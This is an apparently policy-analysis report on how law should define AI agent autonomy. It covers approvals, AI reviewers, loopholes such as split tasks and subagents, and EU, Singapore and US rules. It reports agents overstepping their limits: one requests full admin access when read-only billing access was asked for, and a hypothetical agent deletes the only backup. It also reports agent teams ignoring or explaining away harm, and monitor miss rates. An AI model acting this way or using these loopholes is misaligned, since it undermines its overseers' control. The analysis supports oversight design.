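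California's test and the EU court's approach can also disagree. An expert who studies every recommendation and accepts 97% of them passes California's test, but might still be drawing strongly on the machine under the EU court's approach. An employee who rejects one recommendation in five at random would appear independent in the outcome data but fail California's test. A good test would use the rate of disagreement to decide whether to investigate, and the reviewer's conduct to decide whether the approval was a human decision.

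None of these rules sets a minimum review time, which is probably wise, because a required delay would mostly make people wait for a button to become active. Review time is still useful evidence of whether someone made a decision. The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues needed about half a minute to judge a request properly, so a one-second approval of an action with a long history behind it is hard to defend as a decision.

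### The reading that the evidence supports

The last-input reading is the weakest of the three. People approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and human approvals preceded 90% of the overreach that went ahead under Yan's standing rules. The reading has some value as a rough indicator, because more frequent input goes with more human control on average. In Anthropic's data from October 2025 to April 2026, Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users made most of the execution decisions themselves, and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. These averages can't show whether a particular approval was a decision.

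Anthropic's policy advice is closest to the last-chance reading. The company argues that rules should not require humans to approve every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It says regulators should ask whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene.

The first half of that advice is mostly right. If the manager spent eight seconds on each of the 1,300 tool calls in the cloud-bill example, as Yan's participants did on theirs, approving them all would take almost three hours. Careful review would take 12 hours. The manager would probably be clicking by reflex long before the end. Yan's results count somewhat against Anthropic's view, since approving every action stopped more overreach than either alternative. But Yan's participants reviewed only 18 actions, and the benefit seems unlikely to last over hundreds.

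The second half is good advice for designing products but doesn't work as a test of who made a decision. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues had an excellent opportunity to intervene, with the code in front of them, a warning that the checks were incomplete and no deadline for individual tasks, but they still missed most of the hidden defects. If an unused opportunity to intervene counted as a human decision, the programmers would have chosen every defect they missed.

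That leaves the last-decision reading, which also fits the general British test and California's rules best. On this evidence, an approval should count as a decision about an action only if the person could see what the action would do, understood enough to judge it, could refuse it, and did consider it. What the person could see should include anything in the agent's earlier steps that changed the action's meaning. A company can document most of this by saving what the prompt displayed, who answered it and how long they took. Whether the person considered the request is harder to prove, so it is fair to treat a bare click as a nominal intervention unless there is some sign of judgment, such as a question, a change to the request, or a record of refusing bad requests.

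The laws are a poor guide to autonomy when a program only carries out a choice a person has already made. Under the ICO's draft guidance, designing a system doesn't count as involvement in its later decisions, so a program that deletes every backup after 90 days, exactly as an employee specified, would be solely automated. It would be odd to call that program autonomous, because it chooses nothing. Data-protection law depends on whether someone considered the individual case, while autonomy depends on who made the choice. The ICO's reasoning does apply when the instruction leaves the choice to the agent, as "delete whatever we no longer need" does. Practitioners seem to want the same distinction. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes from interviews and a survey that a permission system should separate the actions available to an agent from the user's request.

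Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of individual actions, which suggests that companies should ask for human decisions at the planning stage, where people seem more likely to exercise judgment than at the prompts that follow. In the cloud-bill example, the manager's approval on Monday at 09:20 is therefore the more likely human decision, but only about what the plan described. If the plan included "resize idle servers" and nothing about backups, the manager made a real decision about the servers, but no human decided to delete the backup.

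## Loopholes that long-running agents open

A rule on autonomous agents can fail to cover the agents its drafters meant to cover, even if every company follows it. Ordinary product features, such as a "continue" button or a nightly schedule, change the quantities the rule measures without changing what the agent does. Nine such gaps matter for long-running agents. Drafters can close each one by adding a clause, but every added clause has a drawback.

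### Approvals that cover too much

A user can sometimes keep an agent going by clicking a button, without judging anything it will do next. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier replaces most permission prompts, but the prompts return if it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on, so a user who approves one command also restarts the unattended work.

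Suppose a law barred any agent from acting more than 60 hours after the last human intervention. Counting from Monday's plan approval at 09:20, the cloud-bill agent would have had to stop at 21:20 on Wednesday, 5 hours and 40 minutes before it deleted the backup. If the manager's click at 10:00 on Wednesday counts, even though the manager didn't read the request, the deadline moves to 22:00 on Friday and the deletion is allowed. Routine clicks therefore defeat the last-intervention definition only if it uses the last-input reading rather than the last-decision reading. They would also defeat a rule based on delegated authority if a click could renew a grant that was about to expire.

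The definition should add a clause that counts a human input only towards actions that the person could see and did consider, and that requires the company to show this. The clause is a stricter version of the nominal-input clause that the UN group dropped. US crash reporting has a similar safeguard, which counts a driver-assistance system as involved if it was on within 30 seconds of the crash. Companies would have to watch staff closely to gather evidence of what they could see and did consider, and the clause would exclude some quick approvals by experts who fully understood the action.

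A company can avoid the argument about clicks by pointing to a standing permission. In the cloud-bill example, it could claim that the manager approved all 1,300 tool calls on Monday by allowing the agent to change servers. The deletion would then count as approved by a human, and a rule that covers only unapproved actions would never apply to this run. This defeats the last-intervention definition, including the last-decision reading if a court interprets Monday's decision broadly enough. The authority definition does better because under it a broad permission counts as more autonomy, not more supervision.

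To close this gap, a standing permission should count as a human decision only for the actions it specifically describes, and an irreversible action should need its own approval. The two main coding agents already have narrow rules for approving an action that an AI reviewer has blocked. In Claude Code, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. Telling the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of a code repository) doesn't approve a force-push unless the user also names the branch, and the approval covers one action unless the user says it is standing. *Auto-review*, OpenAI's guide to the reviewer agent in Codex, describes an override that covers one retry of the exact action the reviewer refused. Under either rule, permission to change servers would not have covered the backup.

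How long the approvals take depends on how many actions count as irreversible. If about ten of the 1,300 tool calls were irreversible, as Anthropic's figures suggest, approving them at half a minute each would take the manager five minutes, though the agent would have to wait until morning for some of the answers. Approvals would take much longer under Waghmare and Sufi's classification, in which more than half of the tools that change anything make irreversible changes.

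Permissions also accumulate. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without approval, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% of users allowed any command. Another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". When people tired of approving requests grant far more access than the work needs, Osmani calls it "permission laundering".

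Agents can also add permissions that a task doesn't need. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and a classifier blocked the attempt.

An agent can accumulate permissions that people approved individually, without anyone deciding whether it should have them all. If an agent has been allowed to read customer records since March and to send email since May, it has been able to email customer records since May. The last-decision reading can miss this because a person did decide on each permission. A rule based on authority also misses it if the regulator assesses each permission separately.

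The remedy is to make every permission expire and to show the person renewing it the complete list of what the agent may do. But expiry brings back the prompts people were trying to escape, and people who see many prompts answer them by reflex. If permissions expired every week, people would probably renew them out of habit more often than they would make a decision. Claude Code instead suspends the broadest permission rules while auto mode is on and restores them when the user leaves it. This takes less of the user's attention but makes safety depend on the classifier.

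### Runs with no clear start or end

Harpy's activation point is easy to find because it has a launch, but a scheduled agent may have no launch. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's routines, now called scheduled tasks, each outside event starts a new session, so two updates to one pull request (a proposed change to shared code) produce two independent sessions. Opening the pull request was a human act that started the agent, though the colleague who opened it may not have known the agent existed. Osmani describes a more extreme case, in which manager agents start on a trigger, send out worker agents, check the results and return only with the decisions that need a person.

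If every restart counts as a new activation, an agent that restarts hourly is never more than an hour past its activation point, even after a year. This defeats the last-intervention definition, and also the authority definition if each restart renews the grant. The clause should measure time from the last human decision about the schedule or trigger. Anthropic already applies this principle to approvals, since the saved prompt that a trigger delivers "can't act as approval or consent for actions during the run".

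A regulator could add an expiry date. Recurring tasks in an open Claude Code session already expire after seven days, but users who want a task to last longer can cancel and recreate it, or use the cloud version, according to Anthropic's guide to those tasks. A legal expiry date would therefore need to cover replacement schedules and bar an agent from renewing its own. Useful automation would also stop when somebody forgot to renew it. If the agent was watching for break-ins, a missed renewal could do more harm than letting the agent run.

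An agent can also carry a goal from one run into a later one. Suppose an agent cuts a company's cloud bill in March and saves a note that the team wants storage kept small. In May, a colleague asks it to set up a test server, and it also deletes some old snapshots. Under the last-input reading, this is hardly autonomous because the colleague gave input only minutes earlier, although nobody in May asked for the deletion. The last-decision reading handles this case correctly, as long as an auditor can see the memory file and trace the goal to March.

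Memory can also defeat a rule based on task length, if evaluators test the model without the notes and skills the agent has collected in use. A rule based on authority fails if the May grant allows deletion without saying what it must be for. A rule based on reversibility is unaffected, because the snapshots are just as hard to restore no matter who wanted them deleted.

When a long conversation is summarised, the user's goals may be preserved better than the limits that came with them. If a user starts a loop in Claude Code without giving it a prompt, a built-in prompt tells the model to continue any unfinished work from the conversation. According to Anthropic, irreversible steps go ahead only if they continue something the transcript already authorised. But the classifier also relies on the transcript to find any limits the user stated, so it can miss one that a summary has dropped. Anthropic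 advises users who need a firm guarantee to write a rule that blocks the action.

Shajari would not presume that an agent keeps its authority after learning has changed it, even if its identity and credentials are the same. A clause could apply this to goals. An agent could carry facts from one run to the next, but its goals would lapse when the run ended unless a person renewed them. This distinction is hard to apply because a statement like "the team wants storage kept small" is both a fact about the team and a goal. The clause would also make people repeat themselves, which they use memory to avoid.

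### Work divided among tasks and agents

Developers have good engineering reasons to split long jobs into short tasks, which are easier to check and let several agents work at once. Osmani describes an OpenAI design in which every issue on a project board gets its own agent workspace. If a law required a licence for agents that complete 40-hour tasks, a company whose planning software divides a week's work into forty one-hour tickets could finish the work with a model far below the threshold.

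The other three definitions also fail if the law counts each ticket separately. If the clock restarts with each ticket, the time since the last intervention never exceeds an hour. Even if a person reads each ticket before starting it, that person never judges the job as a whole. Steps that look reversible one at a time can add up to a permanent loss. An agent with a spending limit of \$300 per ticket can spend \$12,000 over forty tickets without exceeding its authority.

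Subagents create the same problem inside a single run. In the cloud-bill example, the main agent started its subagents on Tuesday. If the law treats each subagent as a new system, the clock for the one that deleted the backup starts then, and the gap falls from 65 hours and 40 minutes to between 27 and 51 hours. If the main agent had instead started that subagent at 02:45 on Thursday, the gap would have been 15 minutes, even though the manager's involvement would have been the same.

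The other measurements also come out smaller. Each subagent has only a short task and its own budget. If a different subagent deletes each copy of the company's accounts, every deletion looks reversible to someone who assesses it separately using Tuesday's files, which still include the other copies.

American banking law has dealt with divided transactions for decades. Banks must report cash transactions of more than \$10,000. *Aggregation*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and the cash paid in, or the cash taken out, totals more than \$10,000 in a business day. All the bank's domestic branches count as one institution, so if it knows that one person made two \$6,000 deposits at different branches on the same day, it must treat them as a single deposit of \$12,000.

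*Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a separate provision of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime to split transactions "for the purpose of evading" the report. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the person is also breaking another federal law or if the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than \$100,000 in twelve months.

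The aggregation rule is the better model for AI agents because it requires no bad motive. Most developers who split a task are not trying to evade anything, so an offence based on purpose would rarely apply to them. Investigators could also spend years arguing about what an engineer intended.

Enforcement of the structuring offence has also been discouraging. The US Treasury's tax inspectorate (TIGTA) found in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) that the Internal Revenue Service had enforced the ban mainly against people and businesses with lawful income, and had compromised the rights of some of them. The money was legal in 91% of the 278 sampled investigations in which the inspectors could determine its source, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. Those people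 may still have broken the law, which applies to both legal and illegal money. But a regulator who copied the offence for AI agents could easily end up punishing small firms for how they organise their software.

An aggregation clause for agents could read: "Actions that serve the same human request count as one run, whichever sessions, tasks or subagents carry them out, if the company knows of the connection or could find it in its own records." Every subagent would then inherit its parent's clock, and limits on spending and irreversible loss would apply to the run's total. To cover task length, evaluators would have to test the whole system, including both the model and the software that divides the work.

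The words "could find it in its own records" go further than the banking rule, which depends on what the bank knows. Without them, a company could avoid the requirement by never checking its records. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that handles cash reports, has considered the case of a customer who gave cash to two agents of the same money-transfer business on one day. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the business knew about both. Subagents are often in a similar position. The billing subagent has no access to the storage subagent's log, but the company running them has both logs, so the company should have the duty to add up their actions.

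The banking rule would need two other changes. A window of one business day is too short for an agent that runs from Monday to Thursday, so the clause should cover the agent's whole run. The threshold should also be easy to revise. The \$10,000 threshold dates from 1970, and lawmakers from both parties were still pressing FinCEN's director to raise it in July 2026 (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*).

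Aggregation requires companies to label every session and subagent with the request it serves and to keep the labels. It can also combine largely unrelated work. If a manager tells an agent to answer customers' emails, a year of separate replies becomes one run that exceeds any sensible limit. Ending the run for counting purposes when a person reviews the work and decides again whether to continue could reduce this problem. Aggregation is harder when work crosses company boundaries. If a company's agent hires a supplier's agent, neither company has the full record, and requiring them to share logs would expose commercial secrets.

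### An AI as the approver

AI systems now give many of the approvals that people used to give. OpenAI describes Codex's version as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the agent's access stays the same. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Under manual approval, people would have had to review the other 720. The AI reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask a person in three.

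A rule that requires "approval" without specifying whose would treat all 713 as supervised. The last-intervention definition, properly stated, excludes them because it counts only human acts. But it fails if a drafter borrows a scheme like that of Feng and colleagues, in which the approving "user" may be another AI. The authority definition fails in the same way if a grant requires independent approval and an AI can supply it. Both definitions therefore need a clause stating that only a natural person's act counts as an approval or an intervention.

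Refusing to count AI review as a human decision can make the safer company look worse. Anthropic reports that in the experiment where testers refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, its auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that it allowed. The comparison covered only obviously dangerous commands, and AI reviewers have missed cases in other tests. Anthropic's classifier missed 7% of attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, even after Anthropic had strengthened it against them. OpenAI's reviewer missed about 10% of invented cases in which an agent went too far. Even so, it would be a mistake to push companies back to relying on people to click "approve". A law can credit AI review as a safeguard without counting it as a human decision.

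AI approval also works less well when the danger lies in the finished system and not in a single command. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight coders running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to \$1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because treating even 27 of the 28 sick patients in the 100-patient test would cost \$108,000, which is over the \$100,000 limit. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

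The teams of agents made worse choices than the single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The difference was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, which involved a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the single agent or from the team's results on another task.

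Srinivasan and colleagues then tried having agents approve one another's work. A reviewer had to accept each subtask before the coder could finish it. They tested separate reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and review by the manager, then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not either.

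The researchers attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data. When they saw it missing patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent. The researchers recorded whether any agent tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Across the five models, these behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the news recommender. The researchers observed the behaviours and did not assign them, so the figures do not prove cause.

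Making one coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and able to change any file, worked much better on the sepsis task. It raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 points, slightly more than replacing the team with a single agent did. When the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements, the gain was 32 points. On the recommender, the gain was less than two points with the safety lead alone and about nine with both the lead and the document, compared with 12 for a single agent. The study covers only Anthropic's models.

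Nine agents can evidently produce a full set of approvals without any of them taking responsibility for the result. If a company wants credit for AI review, a regulator should ask it to name one agent with authority over the whole system and one person who answers for that agent. This adds cost and makes the lead agent a single point of failure.

### Conditions that change after approval

An approval can be specific, informed and recent but still out of date. For example, a person might approve deleting a surplus backup just before a disk failure makes it the only copy of the accounts. Changes to the agent can also make an approval out of date. Suppose a company had approved Claude Code in July because a person confirmed each action. After Anthropic changed the default in August, the classifier might have been confirming most actions, although nobody at the company had decided whether that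 was acceptable.

All four definitions are vulnerable because each relies on an earlier assessment that may be out of date when the agent acts. An informed human decision can still appear to cover an action after the facts behind it have changed. The model may have a longer time horizon than the version the evaluators tested. A step that was reversible may have become irreversible, and a written grant of authority doesn't show whether the reasons for it still hold.

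An approval should therefore lapse when a fact it depended on changes, as under Shajari's scheme, and the agent should recheck those facts immediately before any irreversible step. Claude Code has a limited version of this check. Anthropic explains that before a command that might discard unsaved changes to code, the software looks for such changes and shows the result to the classifier. In a company's wider operations, somebody would have to list the relevant facts and pay for systems that track them. Shajari separates changes that could affect an agent's authority from changes that a reassessment finds do affect it, which would help to stop every minor software update from cancelling every approval. But Shajari concedes that a written requirement does not protect anyone if nobody can reliably observe whether it is met.

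### Which definitions fail

In the table below, a definition fails if the gap lets a company report less autonomy, or lets an action fall outside the rule, while human supervision of the agent stays the same. Where the result depends on the wording, the cell gives the condition.

Split tasks, subagents and changed conditions defeat all four definitions. Each definition has to be applied to some unit, and splitting a task or using subagents makes that unit smaller. When conditions change, the measurement goes out of date. Reversibility and task length withstand most of the other loopholes, but only because they don't measure human control. Clicking "continue" can't make a deletion easier to undo or a model less capable. A company would therefore find it hard to game a rule based on either measure by faking supervision, but it would also get no credit for supervising properly.

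| Gap | Last intervention | Task length | Reversibility | Delegated authority | Defeats all four? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine clicks | Fails if any input counts | Holds | Holds | Fails if a click renews the grant | No |
| Standing permissions | Fails if broad approvals count | Holds | Holds | Holds | No |
| Accumulated permissions | Fails | Holds | Holds | Fails if each grant is assessed alone | No |
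| Schedules and outside events | Fails if a restart counts as activation | Holds | Holds | Fails if a restart renews the grant | No |
| Memory that outlives the run | Fails if any input counts | Fails if tests leave out the memory | Holds | Fails if the grant states no purpose | No |
| Long tasks split into short ones | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Yes |
| Subagents counted as new systems | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Yes |
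| An AI as the approver | Fails if approval need not be human | Holds | Holds | Fails if approval need not be human | No |
| Conditions that change after approval | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Yes |

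## What each definition would do as a legal threshold

A legal threshold has to determine, yes or no, whether a rule applies. A company must be able to find out the answer for its agent, preferably before the agent does anything, and a regulator must be able to check it. Lawmakers have mostly avoided using autonomy this way. Current rules that mention it either require so little autonomy that almost every system qualifies, or use it to adjust duties that something else has triggered.

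### Autonomy in the EU AI Act

The AI Act covers only "AI systems", which it defines partly as systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", but it doesn't state how much autonomy is enough. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interprets the requirement as excluding only systems that people operate entirely by hand, based on the phrase "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" in the Act's recitals. A system that does nothing until somebody types a request still counts as autonomous, because nobody specified its output exactly. A chatbot that asks before every step is therefore autonomous enough for the Act, and so is the cloud-bill agent throughout its run.

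Conventus Law's *EU*, a commentary on the guidelines, objects that most programs run automatically once somebody has written them. Microsoft Word, for example, needs no ongoing intervention from Microsoft. This criticism of the autonomy wording is fair, but it doesn't bring Word under the Act. An AI system must also be able to infer how to produce its outputs, and the recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people. In practice the inference requirement separates AI from other software, since the autonomy requirement excludes almost nothing.

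The Commission also treats automated controls that let people delegate or supervise as indirect human involvement. This does little harm in a guideline about what counts as AI. But if a court applied the same idea to oversight, a company could argue that an AI reviewer is human involvement. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the words mean.

Autonomy matters more for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context. Article 14 is closest to the last-chance reading, because it mostly requires that people can intervene,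 not that they do. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

More autonomy therefore calls for more oversight, but it doesn't make a system high-risk. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what people use it for. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. An agent that reduces a company's cloud spending probably isn't high-risk, however long it runs alone.

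Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. For systems built into products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies. Agents may make compliance difficult once the article applies. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, could produce agents that evade oversight. A stop button is of limited use if the agent has learned to avoid situations in which somebody would press it.

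The Act comes closest to an autonomy threshold in its rules for the models underneath agents. The European Commission says in its answers on agents that a general-purpose model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive in designating it as a systemic risk, which brings extra risk-management duties. But the Commission has set no numerical threshold for autonomy, and it describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

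### Singapore's framework and American standards

Singapore has written more about agents than the EU has, though as guidance and not as law. Its digital ministry, MDDI, announced the first version of its framework in January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA, the ministry's media and technology regulator, published the current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), in May and made a small update in June.

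IMDA separates an agent's reach, which it calls "action-space", from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides for itself how to pursue a goal. Autonomy depends on how involved people are and how much judgment the instructions leave to the agent. The last-intervention definition omits the second factor. Suppose two agents work through the same night without human input, one following a detailed procedure and the other told to use its best judgment. The time since the last human intervention is the same for both, but the first is carrying out far more human decisions. IMDA's definition handles this difference better than a count of hours does.

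IMDA adapts the scale of Feng and colleagues into four levels of human involvement, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes. One useful change is that the supervisor is always a human.

IMDA doesn't set a threshold. It treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact, with autonomy and irreversibility as separate factors. Autonomy makes a mistake more likely, and irreversibility increases its impact. IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data. It also recommends regular audits of whether those approvals still work, for example by monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how fast they respond.

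Dayos, a business-software company in one of IMDA's case studies, turned this into a threshold. It scored every type of request to its IT help desk on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't work on the last 10%, which include security changes.

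Under that scheme, the cloud-bill agent could not have deleted the only backup at 03:00 without an engineer. However, the scheme depends on somebody scoring the requests correctly. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, which is doubtful, because withdrawing someone's access doesn't undo what they have already read. The case study reports savings of \$121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rate.

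American standards bodies have concentrated on identity and permissions. The law firm Pillsbury describes a project at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on how to authenticate agents, define what they may do and enforce those limits inside companies. NIST's work isn't binding, but Pillsbury notes that its frameworks often influence what supervisors expect and buyers demand. If an American threshold for agents comes from this work, it will probably resemble the authority definition, because engineers are learning to record permissions.

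### The precedent of driving automation

Regulators have much more experience with levels of automation in cars. The usual scale comes from SAE International (2021), an engineering association, and runs from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must supervise constantly. At Level 3 the car does all the driving in some conditions, and the driver must take over when asked. At Level 4 it needs no driver within its limits, such as a particular district or type of road, and at Level 5 it has no such limits. SAE avoids the word "autonomous" because autonomy means self-government in law, and even the most advanced driving system obeys its users' commands.

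The manufacturer assigns a car's SAE level. SAE says no set of tests could conclusively verify the level, so it expresses what the designers intended. A Level 3 car remains Level 3 even if the driver improperly falls asleep, and a Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 with a safety driver at the wheel. When the US Department of Transportation adopted the scale in 2016, it told manufacturers to determine their own levels, and the road-safety regulator NHTSA would tell them if it disagreed, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*.

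If the level is based on design intent, a company knows its category before it sells anything. But the level doesn't show whether anyone is supervising the system, and companies can get it wrong. NHTSA found that some had reported Level 2 systems as higher-level ones, and higher-level systems as Level 2.

SAE's levels don't rank how sophisticated the technology is, and similar levels for agents wouldn't either. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather needs far better technology.

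*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) proposes a six-level scale for agents, modelled on SAE's. Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, leaves open how an auditor could verify that an agent operates at its claimed level, and whether one system should have a single level. The cloud-bill agent illustrates both problems. On Monday it fit level 2, in which a person approves a plan and the agent carries it out. If the plan didn't mention backups, the agent had left that level by Thursday, although it would still have been labelled level 2. Reavis answers that software must enforce the boundaries, because a written policy is meaningless if the agent has access to what the policy forbids.

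American crash reporting rules account for drivers who take over just before a crash, which the levels can't do. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and requires named companies to report certain crashes. A crash qualifies if the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash was over. Suppose a car drives itself towards a parked truck and the driver grabs the wheel two seconds before impact. On the last-input reading, a human was in control, but the order still requires the company to report the crash. Even a failed attempt to switch the system on within the 30 seconds counts as engagement.

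The order determines which crashes must be reported, not who was at fault, so it can be broad. It also makes the choice of level less important. Companies must report deaths, hospital treatment, airbag deployments and collisions with pedestrians or cyclists for Level 2 systems as well as for Levels 3 to 5. For Levels 3 to 5, they must also report tow-aways and crashes that only damage property. A company that passed off a Level 4 system as Level 2 would therefore avoid reporting only these less serious crashes.

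In its May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, NHTSA kept the order in its current form and announced plans to make it a permanent regulation. The agency rejected a proposal to stop collecting Level 2 reports, because they had informed numerous investigations.

A 30-second window suits a car but would be useless for an agent. Wednesday's click, for example, came 17 hours before the deletion. The better equivalent is the whole run, so that an agent would count as engaged if it took any step in the run that led to the loss, even if a person gave the final approval. A nominal click could not then keep an incident out of the records, and no one would have to establish whether the click was a real decision before filing a report.

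### Four draft thresholds

A law that imposes heavier duties has to be more selective than a reporting rule. Suppose a legislature wants companies to register certain agents, keep their logs and name a person responsible for them. The table states each definition as a one-sentence threshold for that law. The numbers are illustrative. Every draft assumes that subagents and split tasks count as one run and that only a person can approve.

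| Definition | The law applies to an agent that ... |
|---|---|
| Last intervention | acts more than eight hours after the last human decision that covered the action, or without any such decision |
| Task length | completes at least half of the tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours in the kind of work it does |
| Reversibility | can cause a loss of more than \$10,000 that nobody can reverse |
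| Delegated authority | has permission to spend more than \$10,000, or permanently delete data, in one run without a person approving the particular action |

Four systems show how differently these sentences work. All of them run on the best public model.

The first is an office chatbot that can send email and pay invoices of up to \$20,000, but shows the user each step and waits for approval. The second is a coding agent that receives a list of bugs at 18:00 and works until 07:00 on a copy of the code in a sandbox. A developer decides in the morning what to use. The third is a trading agent that buys and sells three named shares with up to \$50,000 of its firm's money and cannot borrow. It works under a mandate that a manager signed on Monday at 08:00 for the whole week. The fourth is the cloud-bill agent, whose permissions let it delete a backup that would cost \$40,000 to reconstruct.

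| System | Last intervention | Task length | Reversibility | Delegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that asks | Not covered | Not yet; later, if evaluators supply the approvals | Covered | Not covered |
| Overnight coding agent | Covered from 02:00 | Not yet | Not covered | Not covered |
| Trading agent | Covered from Monday at 16:00 | Not yet | Covered | Covered |
| Cloud-bill agent | Covered from Monday at 17:20 | Not yet | Covered | Covered |

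The task-length threshold doesn't separate the four systems. Public models are still below 40 hours on METR's figures, so the law would cover none of the systems in December 2026. Once models pass 40 hours, it would cover all four at once, except possibly the chatbot, which would stall in a test without a person to answer it. The other three would become covered even if people used and supervised them exactly as before.

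The last-intervention threshold separates the chatbot from the rest, as a test of autonomy should. But it treats the coding agent, which can do little harm, the same as the cloud-bill agent. Its timing is also awkward, because the cloud-bill agent is outside the law on Monday afternoon but comes under it at 17:20, once eight hours have passed since the manager approved the plan. The company then has to register the agent, although nobody has done anything to change its status.

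A drafter could avoid this by covering any agent that is *set up* to act more than eight hours after the last human decision. This resembles the UN group's wording, "is capable of", and a regulator could check it in advance from the agent's schedule and settings. But actual supervision would no longer count. If two agents have the same schedule, a manager who studies one agent's work every two hours has the same duties as a manager who doesn't check the other's at all.

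The reversibility threshold covers the chatbot because a settled payment of \$20,000 may be impossible to recover. That might be right for a law about safe payments, but it is a mistake in a law about autonomy, since a person approves every payment. The threshold also covers the trading agent, because the agent would lose more than \$10,000 if its shares fell by over a fifth. Its firm could take it outside the law by cutting the cap to \$10,000, which would also make the agent safer.

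The authority threshold gives the most sensible results. It covers the trading agent and the cloud-bill agent and leaves out the other two. It would have covered the cloud-bill agent from 09:20 on Monday, long before the deletion. The law would not have applied to that agent if it had not been given permission to delete.

However, this draft combines authority with other criteria. The words "without a person approving the particular action" come from the last-intervention definition, and "permanently" comes from reversibility. Without the first phrase, the draft would cover the chatbot, because it has permission to pay large invoices. As written, the draft excludes the chatbot even if its user clicks yes without reading. The last-intervention draft would cover it in that case if a regulator could prove the clicks were nominal.

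### Evidence, timing and incentives

A threshold is only as good as a regulator's ability to check it, and companies will change their behaviour to stay outside it.

| Definition | Evidence a regulator needs | When it can check | Behaviour it rewards | Wrongly catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last intervention | Logs of actions, what each prompt displayed, who answered and how | During use and after harm | Regular human decisions, or regular clicking if proof is weak | The sandboxed coding agent | Harm within eight hours of a broad approval |
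| Task length | Results on timed tasks | Before release | Weaker models, or weaker test results | A capable agent under close supervision | A weak agent with permission to delete |
| Reversibility | A list of tools, tests of the undo functions, estimates of loss | Partly before use; fully only after harm | Backups, drafts and spending caps | The chatbot whose payments a person approves | Harm that nobody has priced, such as a leaked medical record |
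| Delegated authority | Permission settings and records of approvals | Before and during use | Narrow permissions, or extra prompts for show | An agent whose manager watches every action but need not approve it | An agent that persuades someone else to act |

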